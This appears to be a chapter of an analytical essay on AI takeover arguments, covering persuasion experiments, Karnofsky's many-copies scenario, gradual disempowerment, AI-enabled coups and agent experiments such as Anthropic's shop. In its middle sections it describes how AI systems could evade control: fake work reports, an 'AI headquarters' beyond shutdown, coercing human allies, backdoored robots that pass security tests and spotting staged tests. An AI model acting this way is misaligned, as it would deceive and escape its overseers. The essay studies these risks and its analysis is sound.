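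On the other hand, people might have a much larger advantage than a queen. titotal imagines the world's armed forces united against an AI that still depends on humans for electricity, and argues that intelligence would not easily protect it from a missile aimed at its servers. People could also use other AI systems, which the Jerusalem rules forbade. A player with an extra rook who could consult Stockfish would win almost every game. titotal suggests that a less intelligent AI working with people might likewise defeat a more intelligent one acting alone.

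The chess results also suggest that people should protect the time they have to make decisions. An AI that could force them to decide within seconds would have the advantage Leela had over Nakamura. A rule that delayed important decisions by a week would put people closer to Benjamin's position, provided they knew which decisions to examine.

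## How persuasive AI systems have proved in experiments, 2023 to 2026

A boxed AI would have to persuade someone to let it out. The claim that it could do so assumes that persuasiveness keeps increasing with intelligence until even someone determined to refuse gives in. The role-played trials could not test this assumption because a human played the AI. Since 2023, researchers have tested how persuasive real AI systems are on more than 100,000 people.

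In most of these experiments, participants rate how far they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchange typed messages with an AI instructed to change their mind, and rate the statement again. A control group chats about something harmless, and the persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' ratings afterwards. An effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in ten moved by 100 and nobody else moved. The average is the same in both cases, even though they are very different results for someone choosing a gatekeeper.

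### Against human persuaders

In an early comparison, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Some opponents also received personal details about the participant. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants agreed with their opponent more after the debate were 81.7% higher than with human opponents. That increase would raise a 50% chance to about 64.5%. Without the details, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that could easily have been luck.

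The human debaters had little reason to try hard, so in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid theirs to succeed. They gave 888 people a ten-question quiz with money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and the rest had a partner who argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Quiz takers chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer 67.5% of the time and a paid human's answer 59.9% of the time. When the partner argued for a wrong answer, they chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human. People working alone got 70% of the questions right, but accuracy fell to 55% when Claude argued for wrong answers. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not reliably more persuasive than the humans overall.

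*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the hardest contest, which ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included the best performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants, canvassers from a British fundraising company, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the political issues, were paid to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models ranged from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

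| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

None of the 275 laypeople and debaters did better than the AI did on average. The coached debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

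But the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the persuaders, the number of claims predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

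This weakens the result as support for the escape claim. The AI seems to have won by supplying more material, and there is no sign that it found arguments a champion debater couldn't. In Vinge's terms, it was faster than its rivals but not a deeper mind. A gatekeeper could remove that advantage by accepting only short, slow messages. But the AI would still be as persuasive as an elite debater, and a more intelligent system might make much better use of 50 words.

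Human-made adverts are easier for AI to beat. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) measured support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. Chatting with an AI raised support by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video, although a chat also holds people's attention for longer. AI does not do better in every comparison, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that results varied widely between studies, largely because of differences in context.

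### What ten times the computing power would add

To see whether larger models persuade better, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 models write 720 short political messages. They tested these on 25,982 Americans, some of whom read a human-written message or none. A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. The effect rose by 1.26 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of that number, so a model ten times larger gains

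$$1.26 \times \ln 10 = 1.26 \times 2.303 \approx 2.9$$

points. Going from 1 billion parameters to 10 billion adds as much as going from 100 billion to a trillion.

Larger models did better mainly because they more reliably wrote coherent text that stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for this, model size no longer made a clear difference. The best models already had perfect scores for coherence and relevance, so they expected the persuasiveness of single messages to level off soon. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a related result, in which a small model struggled to make its language more or less persuasive on request, while larger models could do so.

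Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 issues. Talking with a model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a message from it. So the expected ceiling on persuasion applied to single messages, and an AI could exceed it by holding a conversation.

In these conversations, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added 1.59 points. If a model trained with computing power $C_0$ has an effect of $P_0$, the fitted line predicts that one trained with $C$ will have an effect of

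$$P = P_0 + 1.59\,\log_{10}\frac{C}{C_0}$$

The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, had an effect of about 11.8 points. Ten times the computing power would raise that to 13.4 points, a hundred times to 15, and a million times to 21.3. Reaching 50 points would take 24 tenfold increases, or 24 years even if effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate.

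This line is only a rough guide because it combines two kinds of model. Among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, the gain was 1.83 points per tenfold increase in computing power. Among models that companies had trained by their own methods, it was only 0.32 points, with an uncertainty range of −1.18 to 1.85. The benefit of extra computing power could therefore be zero for the kind of model people actually use.

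Training methods can also matter more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably equal in size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Another method, in which a second model picked the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn, raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9. AI systems could therefore suddenly become more persuasive without more computing power. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would have an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

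General ability doesn't reliably predict persuasiveness either. xAI reported that its model Grok 4 scored roughly twice as high as an earlier OpenAI model on a difficult test of expert knowledge, but Chen and colleagues found Grok 4 the least persuasive model overall. The line also describes average opinions on a scale that stops at 100. We can't infer from it whether a much more intelligent system would discover a kind of argument that no existing model uses, or how likely one resolute person is to give in.

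### From opinion to action

Opening an AI's box is an action, and people's actions often don't match their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which AI models asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The experiments included 14,779 people and covered eight causes, including nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

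The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Across the 15 conditions of the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second, instructing the AI to argue with facts changed opinions the most but gained the fewest signatures. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, and gained signatures mainly from those who had.

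A gatekeeper determined to keep the system contained would have to drop the opinion that it should stay contained, and then act against that opinion. The experiments show that AI can produce each change, but mostly in different people. They more closely match the case of a gatekeeper who already partly wants to release the system and needs a reason to do it today.

The actions were also low-stakes. In their contest with the canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence, although the canvassers' company had spent seven years raising money for that charity. When the researchers offered a new £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect either effect. Nobody has tested whether an AI can talk people into something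 that could get them fired.

### People who had made up their minds

The best-known study of firmly held beliefs is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they thought supported it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in three rounds of conversation. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later.

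Other researchers have since repeated the result. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites an average reduction in belief of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. Costello and others reported in 2026 that AI models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories, so an AI's claims need not be true to be persuasive. But most people in the original experiment believed their theory less without abandoning it, and none had promised anyone to keep believing it.

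The contest with experts produced the figure most favourable to the escape claim. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, against 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. The conversations typically lasted about a quarter of an hour. However, some of these people may have been only slightly opposed, and they had no reason to hold out. Changing your mind about housing policy after hearing new facts is sensible, whereas the gatekeeper's job is to refuse even when the argument seems good. The quiz takers did have a reason to resist, since wrong answers cost them money, and they rejected Claude's wrong answers more often than they accepted them.

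A gatekeeper would also know what the AI was trying to do. To test how much that helps, Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned some participants that people can instruct chatbots to persuade and that chatbots may present facts selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this short warning reduced the chatbot's effect on participants' opinions by 48%. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable further difference.

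Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found much the same with 1,500 British adults and a version of GPT-5.6. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points when participants saw no notice and 13.1 when a label identified it as AI. Almost everyone already knew they were talking to a machine, so the label gave them no new information. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its aim, the effect fell to 6.3 points.

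If a few sentences can halve the effect, months of training might reduce it much further. But half the effect remained even when people had just read that the chatbot would try to persuade them, so awareness alone does not eliminate it.

### Influence over weeks and months

The field experiment by Velez and colleagues is the closest test of slow, hidden influence like that of Vinge's prisoner. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began to argue against some participants' views of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted the conversation.

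Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. At the end of the study, a single open argument about the policy with other participants moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. In a hypothetical vote, these effects would be gains of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The main problem was that the subject came up in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants never saw it, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it. Those who did see it changed little. They also found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. However, the instructions were deliberately restrained, and a system trying to influence one particular person could choose its own subjects and moments.

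Repetition can also work against the persuader. In the quiz, Liu and colleagues found that Claude began about 13 percentage points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point of that lead with each question. When quiz takers remained confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Human persuaders did not lose trust in this way. But the researchers chose at random when Claude had to deceive. An AI with a long-term plan could instead stay honest for months and lie only once, on the question that mattered to its plan.

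Most of the effect of a single conversation fades. In the 2025 study of conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of it remained after one month. In the contest with experts, an average shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later. This fading matters a great deal in an election but much less in the AI-box case, because a gatekeeper who lets the AI out and later regrets it cannot close the box again.

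Research on real relationships with AI has hardly begun. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected four weekly conversations from each of 770 Italians, but published them as data for others to analyse and did not report an overall effect. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks. To study the psychological effects of AI companions, the researchers varied how strongly the AI encouraged a relationship. Neither project tried to get anyone to break a rule for the AI's sake. No experiment has covered a gatekeeper who has worked with a system for two years and come to regard it as a friend.

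### One gatekeeper or a million users

No experiment has tested a system far above human skill against one trained person whose only task is to refuse. The AI in these studies beat experts by a few points on an opinion scale, a much smaller gap than the escape claim assumes. The participants had volunteered for paid conversations, which usually lasted minutes. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that earlier work also concentrated on public policy and on people in Britain and the United States.

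The results can be read as showing diminishing returns in persuasion. Each tenfold increase in computing power adds only a point or two. The AI's lead over experts vanishes when it has to write at their speed, and a short warning halves its effect. There may also be a limit to how far anyone can change another person's mind by text. On this reading, a careful owner who chose a stubborn gatekeeper, explained the danger and allowed only brief messages would have a good chance of keeping the AI in the box.

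The other reading is that averages hardly matter when an AI talks to millions of people and needs only one who is unusually receptive. Suppose that willingness to help an AI escape follows a bell curve, and that only people at least four standard deviations above the average would do it, or about 32 in a million. If a conversation moves everyone by 0.36 standard deviations, the modest average effect that Velez and colleagues found for the open argument, the number rises to about 136, roughly four times as many. Real extremes may not follow a bell curve, though, and Velez and colleagues found that people with stronger opinions moved less, if anything.

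If each person has a probability $p$ of giving way, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ people does so is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at one in a million and $n$ at a million, this comes to 63%. But the receptive person must also be able to release the system, and an ordinary user has no access to the computers it runs on. If only 50 people could release it, the chance would be about 1 in 20,000. Users who refuse could also report the attempt, and if one in a thousand did, a million attempts would produce about a thousand reports.

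The second reading therefore applies mainly to AI systems that already have many users, and only when some of those users can do something that matters. An owner who keeps a system boxed can choose who talks to it and how many of those people must agree to release it. If two people must agree and each has a one-in-a-million chance of giving way, the chance that both do is one in a trillion, as long as they decide independently. They might not, because the first person convinced could help convince the second.

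## Many copies and delegated authority: the argument restated from 2022

Requiring two people to approve an AI's release is useful only if the AI is locked up. Companies now connect their AI systems to the internet and sell access to millions of customers, many of whom let the systems write software, send email and spend money. Since 2022, several writers have restated the takeover claim for this situation. They replace the single, highly intelligent AI in a box with many AI workers, which might seize power together or receive it from the people who use them.

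### A population instead of a genius

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, made an influential version of the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes. He asked readers to suppose that AI systems with roughly human abilities were cooperating to overthrow humanity, and left the reasons they might do so for later essays. He found Bostrom's superpowers plausible but argued that even without them, AIs no cleverer than people could win because there would be so many of them. He compared them to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet who were trying to bring down our civilization over the internet.

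His estimate of their number relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. A developer that has just finished training a model could use the same amount of computing to run

$$N = \frac{C}{r\,Y}$$

copies for a year. $C$ is the number of operations the training took, $r$ is the number of operations one copy needs each second, and $Y$ is the number of seconds in a year, about 31.6 million. Karnofsky set $C$ at $10^{30}$ and $r$ at $10^{14}$, which gives about 317 million copies, or 6% of the world's 5 billion people of working age. He adapted these inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing such a system would need. He assumed that it would arrive around 2036.

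| Inputs | Operations to train | Operations per second to run | Copies for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's | $10^{30}$ | $10^{14}$ | 317 million |
| The same, with Cotra's central running cost | $10^{30}$ | $10^{15}$ | 32 million |
| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | $10^{26}$ | $10^{14}$ | 32,000 |

The training figure in the last row comes from Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), in which the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released that year took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. If developers could train a human-level system with that few operations, the same amount of computing would run only about as many copies as a large company has employees. More efficient training methods therefore make Karnofsky's starting population smaller, unless they also reduce the computing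 needed to run each copy.

It is also unclear what counts as one copy. A model that uses all of its 100 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) needs about 200 billion operations per token. At $10^{14}$ operations a second, it could write about 500 tokens a second, while a fast typist manages about two. But a model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it takes one useful step, and chips producing text often run well below full speed. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

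Karnofsky regarded the first population as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on each chip. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute is growing tenfold a year. At that rate, 32,000 copies would become 317 million in four years.

### What 10,000 agents can do

The roughly 10,000 AI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours show what a large group can achieve. Together they worked up to 880,000 hours, which is what 440 full-time employees work in a year.

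Extra agents help only with work that they can divide among themselves. If a share $s$ of a job has to happen in sequence, then $n$ agents finish it faster than one agent by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s + \dfrac{1-s}{n}}$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If 10,000 agents can divide all of the work, they are 10,000 times as fast as one. If 1% of the work has to happen in sequence, they are only 99 times as fast, and if 10% does, they are 10 times as fast. Faster agents can shorten the sequential part, unless it consists of waiting for something outside the computer, such as the two years between a woman's breast scans.

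Another reason mathematics suits large groups of agents is that a computer can check a finished proof, so thousands of failed attempts waste only computing time. A failed attempt to seize a power station, by contrast, would put everyone else on guard. Copies of one model also tend to have the same blind spots, so 10,000 copies are less useful than 10,000 equally able mathematicians with different ideas.

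A large population does not always have much power. Around 1900, roughly a thousand senior officials, nearly all of them British, governed almost 300 million people in India. They controlled the army, the treasury and the courts, and their subjects seldom acted together.

Karnofsky assumed that the AIs would act together, and described how they might gain control of property and weapons. They would need an "AI headquarters", his term for a place where people could not switch them off. The AIs might recruit human allies with money, threats or promises, and these allies could rent servers and buy land in their own names. AIs working for a company could send it fake reports of useful work while using its machines for their own projects. If people kept the number of AIs small, a single AI that broke into enough servers could copy itself and would face little competition for the world's computing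 power.

One objection is that many companies and governments would have AI, so no single system could dominate. Karnofsky replied that this balance wouldn't help if the AIs sided with each other against people. His reply depends on that assumption, which is the hardest part of his argument to judge. Identical copies could find it easy to agree, since each would probably reason as the others do. But because the copies are alike, their owners can also put one through thousands of staged opportunities to rebel and learn how the others would behave. The test fails if the copy can tell that the opportunity isn't real.

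### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the world even if no AI ever tried to take it. In its view, economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well mainly because they needed people to function. Voters and shoppers influence these systems deliberately, but a government also has to look after its population to some extent because it needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so people earn most of the country's income by working and decide what most of its money is spent on.

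Suppose a government collects 100 units of tax, 80 of them from people's work. A general strike would soon force it to negotiate. If AI companies later pay 95 of the 100 units, the same strike would threaten only 5 of them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less answerable to their citizens because they need less from them.

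They expect something similar in culture. An ideology that ruined its followers used to decline with them, but AI systems could keep spreading one that harmed everybody.

No one would have to want this outcome, because each step towards it would make sense to whoever took it. A company that checks all its AI's decisions loses business to one that doesn't. Students avoid training for jobs they expect AI to take, so fewer people can do those jobs and employers have more reason to automate them. Patel expects automated firms to win by ordinary competition, which would add to this pressure.

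Kulveit and colleagues also argue that remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on them. In a simplified model they adapt from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise during the early years of automation, then collapse before machines can do every task. Workers could therefore be doing better than ever shortly before they lose their bargaining power.

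In the milder outcome, people stay rich but control less and less of what happens. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. Norway discovered large oil fields in 1969 and remains a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions. Retired people do little paid work but have plenty of political influence because they vote. These cases suggest that influence can outlast economic usefulness, at least for a while. But no country has ever been able to do without nearly all of its people. Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and army, and pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day.

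*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Voters who saw their jobs disappear might interrupt it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to prevent that by influencing policy and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Tobacco companies delayed regulation, but many countries eventually imposed it.

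### Coups that need fewer people

Governments also depend on people's willingness to obey. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within three days.

Davidson and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could let a very small group seize power without the many people whose cooperation they would otherwise need. Political or military leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. The head of an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to one person, so that military robots pass every security test and later join a coup. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design until they were strong enough to seize power.

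The AI in these scenarios may have no ambitions of its own. It supplies skill and labour, while someone in a position of authority provides the access. A general whom the state already trusts with its drones is far better placed than a cleverer outsider, which supports Patel's view that power comes mostly from authority. Intelligence still matters because it lets the drones operate without human crews, who could refuse orders.

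Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and give several independent institutions access to the most capable systems. These precautions work best against someone who does not yet control the institutions that enforce them.

A coup could also lead to a takeover by the AI itself. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them and could not easily use people to control those systems. An AI with different aims from the plotters could then keep the power it had seized.

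### Capability, power and permission

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that society can prevent much of this by deciding what AI is allowed to do. Their argument in *AI as Normal Technology* relies on distinguishing capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which also depends on what people let it control. An AI bookkeeper might be able to run a company's finances, but the company could let it prepare payments and require a person to approve any above £1,000. This applies the security principle of "least privilege", under which each user or program gets only the access its job requires. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour audits and fail-safes, which stop or limit a system when something goes wrong.

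They expect people to have time to set such limits, because a new capability takes a long time to change the world. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference divide this process into stages, each with its own delays. Researchers develop language models, and a company turns one into a product, such as an editor that writes code. Some people start making simple apps with it, and organisations and habits change later to make full use of it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks of not modernising it.

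Such delays lie outside the AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor barely discuss AI that improves itself. The writer Scott Alexander considers self-improvement central to the dispute.

*AI is not normal technology* (2026) replies that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, that doesn't show that AI resembles earlier technologies or that the effects will stay gradual. A factory owner who replaced steam engines with electric motors still needed workers to run the machines, but AI may eventually replace both the workers and the managers.

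Slow adoption on average also offers little protection if the least careful organisations adopt quickly. In July 2025, after an update, the chatbot Grok from Elon Musk's company xAI called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts. About a week later, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. People who want to seize power, or governments that fear a rival, may not wait for the years of testing that a hospital might do.

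In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) say competition between the United States and China could push both to automate military decisions. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating nuclear launch decisions, and suggest that a weaker state losing ground might find such automation attractive. They also acknowledge that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything, which gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's position.

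Scale can also make existing rules inadequate, even if no individual AI is very intelligent. An essay published by O'Reilly notes that the supply of human labour once limited surveillance to a few people, whereas AI makes it possible to watch entire populations. A law that was adequate when each act of surveillance took an officer's time may be too weak once a chip can do the same work in a fraction of a second.

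Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power seems right, and it explains why a capable model can have little influence. But it makes safety depend on institutions refusing to give AI more control even when granting it would be profitable. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (2026), they argue for making society more resilient to attacks and accidents instead of restricting which models companies may release, but they acknowledge that governments have so far been reluctant to pay for this.

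### Chips, electricity and human hands

Every copy needs hardware. An H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs at most about $10^{15}$ operations a second and uses about 700 watts. Karnofsky's 317 million copies would occupy 32 million such chips running at full speed. The chips alone would draw about 22 gigawatts, roughly the output of 22 large nuclear reactors. Newer chips are more efficient, but nobody could hide a population of that size. The 32,000 copies in the table would need only 3,200 chips and a little over two megawatts, which one small data centre could provide. An AI headquarters is much more plausible at this size, but so few copies could not outnumber humanity.

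Cutting off an AI's electricity would stop it much sooner than cutting off its supply of new chips. A data centre disconnected from the grid stops when its batteries and backup generators run out. Chips last for years, so an AI that lost access to new ones would have time to look for another source. Another source would be hard to find, because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC makes most of those chips in Taiwan. Both companies depend on thousands of suppliers.

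The people who keep this equipment running have a lot of leverage, even if machines do nearly everything else. Suppose 1% of the work in an economy still requires a person. If the number of people doing that work stays the same, the economy can grow at most a hundredfold, no matter how many AIs join it. If those people stop, production stops too. Their leverage disappears only when machines can do the last 1%, though until then they might not know whom they are working for.

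Dependence on people therefore limits an AI that wants to survive and rule much more than it limits an AI that only wants to destroy, or a human ruler who can still order others to maintain the machines. Karnofsky thought AIs might get around this limit by hiring people or by helping to manufacture robots with hidden flaws that would let the AIs take them over.

Capable robots would remove the need for human physical labor. They could maintain power lines and build and guard factories, so a government or an AI that owned enough of them would not have to fear a strike or a mutiny. There are still far too few robots for this. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at the end of 2024, most of which repeat a few movements in a fixed place, while about 3.5 billion people have jobs. If the number of robots doubled every two years, it would equal the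 number of workers in about 19 years, or in less than five if robots helped build more robots and the number doubled every six months. The rate of growth depends on mines, factories and permits as well as on how well AI can control a mechanical hand.

### What remains of the box argument

These arguments no longer need some of the assumptions behind the AI box, as the table shows.

| Assumption | AI box | Many copies | Gradual disempowerment | AI-enabled coup |
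|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI far exceeds human cognitive skill | Yes | No | No | In some scenarios |
| It can learn what it needs from very little data | In Yudkowsky's story | No | No | No |
| It must escape its owners' control | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| It seeks power for itself | Yes | Yes | No | No, its users do |
| People cannot take control back in time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The case for concern is easier to defend without the claims that a machine could deduce physics from a falling apple or talk its way past any guard. Karnofsky's version replaces high returns to intelligence with high returns to extra workers, which Amdahl's law can also limit. It also assumes the workers are good at their jobs, which researchers have begun to measure in experiments with AI agents that handle money and tools.

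All the versions still assume that people could not reverse what had happened. A bank that gives its lending decisions to AI can take them back next month if it still employs people who know how to lend. Ten years later those people may have retired, and the bank may have competitors that never employed any. Airlines face a milder form of this problem, and many of them have pilots practise flying by hand even though the autopilot does most of the flying.

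## AI agents with money, tools and internet access, 2023 to 2026

The AI-box argument assumes that the owner keeps the system sealed off, and this was the first of its assumptions to fail. In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT browse the web, run code and use outside services such as the grocery company Instacart. A week later the developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in a loop so it could set its own tasks and carry them out online. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate an ordinary computer by reading the screen and moving the cursor.

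Companies gave AI agents money, tools and internet access without any AI having to persuade them. Customers will pay more for a system that can book a flight than for one that can only explain how, and each company could expect its competitors to offer such access if it did not. Chalmers had foreseen that owners would have reasons to give a useful system more access, and Sotala had listed competition among the reasons for releasing one.

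Models in 2023 could do little with the tools and internet access they had. That April, an anonymous user set up an Auto-GPT agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted about them on Twitter, but got no further. Agents have become far more capable since then, and several groups have measured what they achieve with tools and money.

### Freelance projects

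In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could do paid freelance work. They bought samples of finished work, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, and built a test of 240 projects in fields such as architecture, game development and video production. Each project includes a written brief, the files needed to carry it out, and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest took more than 100 hours.

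The agent gets the brief and the files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The projects it completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so it succeeded mostly on cheap projects. Evaluators judged 46% of the agents' work to be of poor quality and 36% incomplete, and about 18% of it contained corrupted or unusable files. Some videos lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes, and in one set of pictures a house looked different from one view to the next. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to the agents' inability to check their own work, especially when that required looking at a building or playing a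 game.

By November 2026 the rate was 41.3%, up from 2.5% just over a year earlier, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which describes the company's model of that name. The odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, rose about 27-fold, from 0.026 to 0.70. Odds measure the improvement better than the ratio of the two rates does, because a rate can't go above 100% and odds have no upper limit.

The index leaves out some of the hardest parts of freelancing, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see whether the work succeeds. For every project in the test, someone else had already found the client, agreed a price and written the brief. An agent could therefore score 100% and still be unable to earn a living, because strangers would have no reason to hire it. Experiments in which agents run a business cover more of this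 work.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, which the staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office messaging system. People from Andon Labs restocked the shop when it asked.

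Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied it would keep the request in mind. It told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and it sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. It offered a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. After one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced it would end the discounts, then brought them back within days. For a night and a morning, it claimed to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer and a red tie.

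Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none of the company's vending agents had made a meaningful profit, although its staff regularly stepped in to help.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with newer models, in which loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic had also changed how the agent, Claudius, worked. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, and it had to research the price and delivery time before quoting a customer. Anthropic counted this procedure among the most useful changes and concluded that "bureaucracy matters". Some of the improvement therefore came from better organisation, and it is impossible to tell how much came from a more intelligent model.

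Anthropic also appointed a second agent as chief executive, to impose discipline. It cut the number of discounts by about 80% but tripled the refunds, and it approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. They ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots, which is a problem for any plan that relies on many copies of one model to supervise one another.

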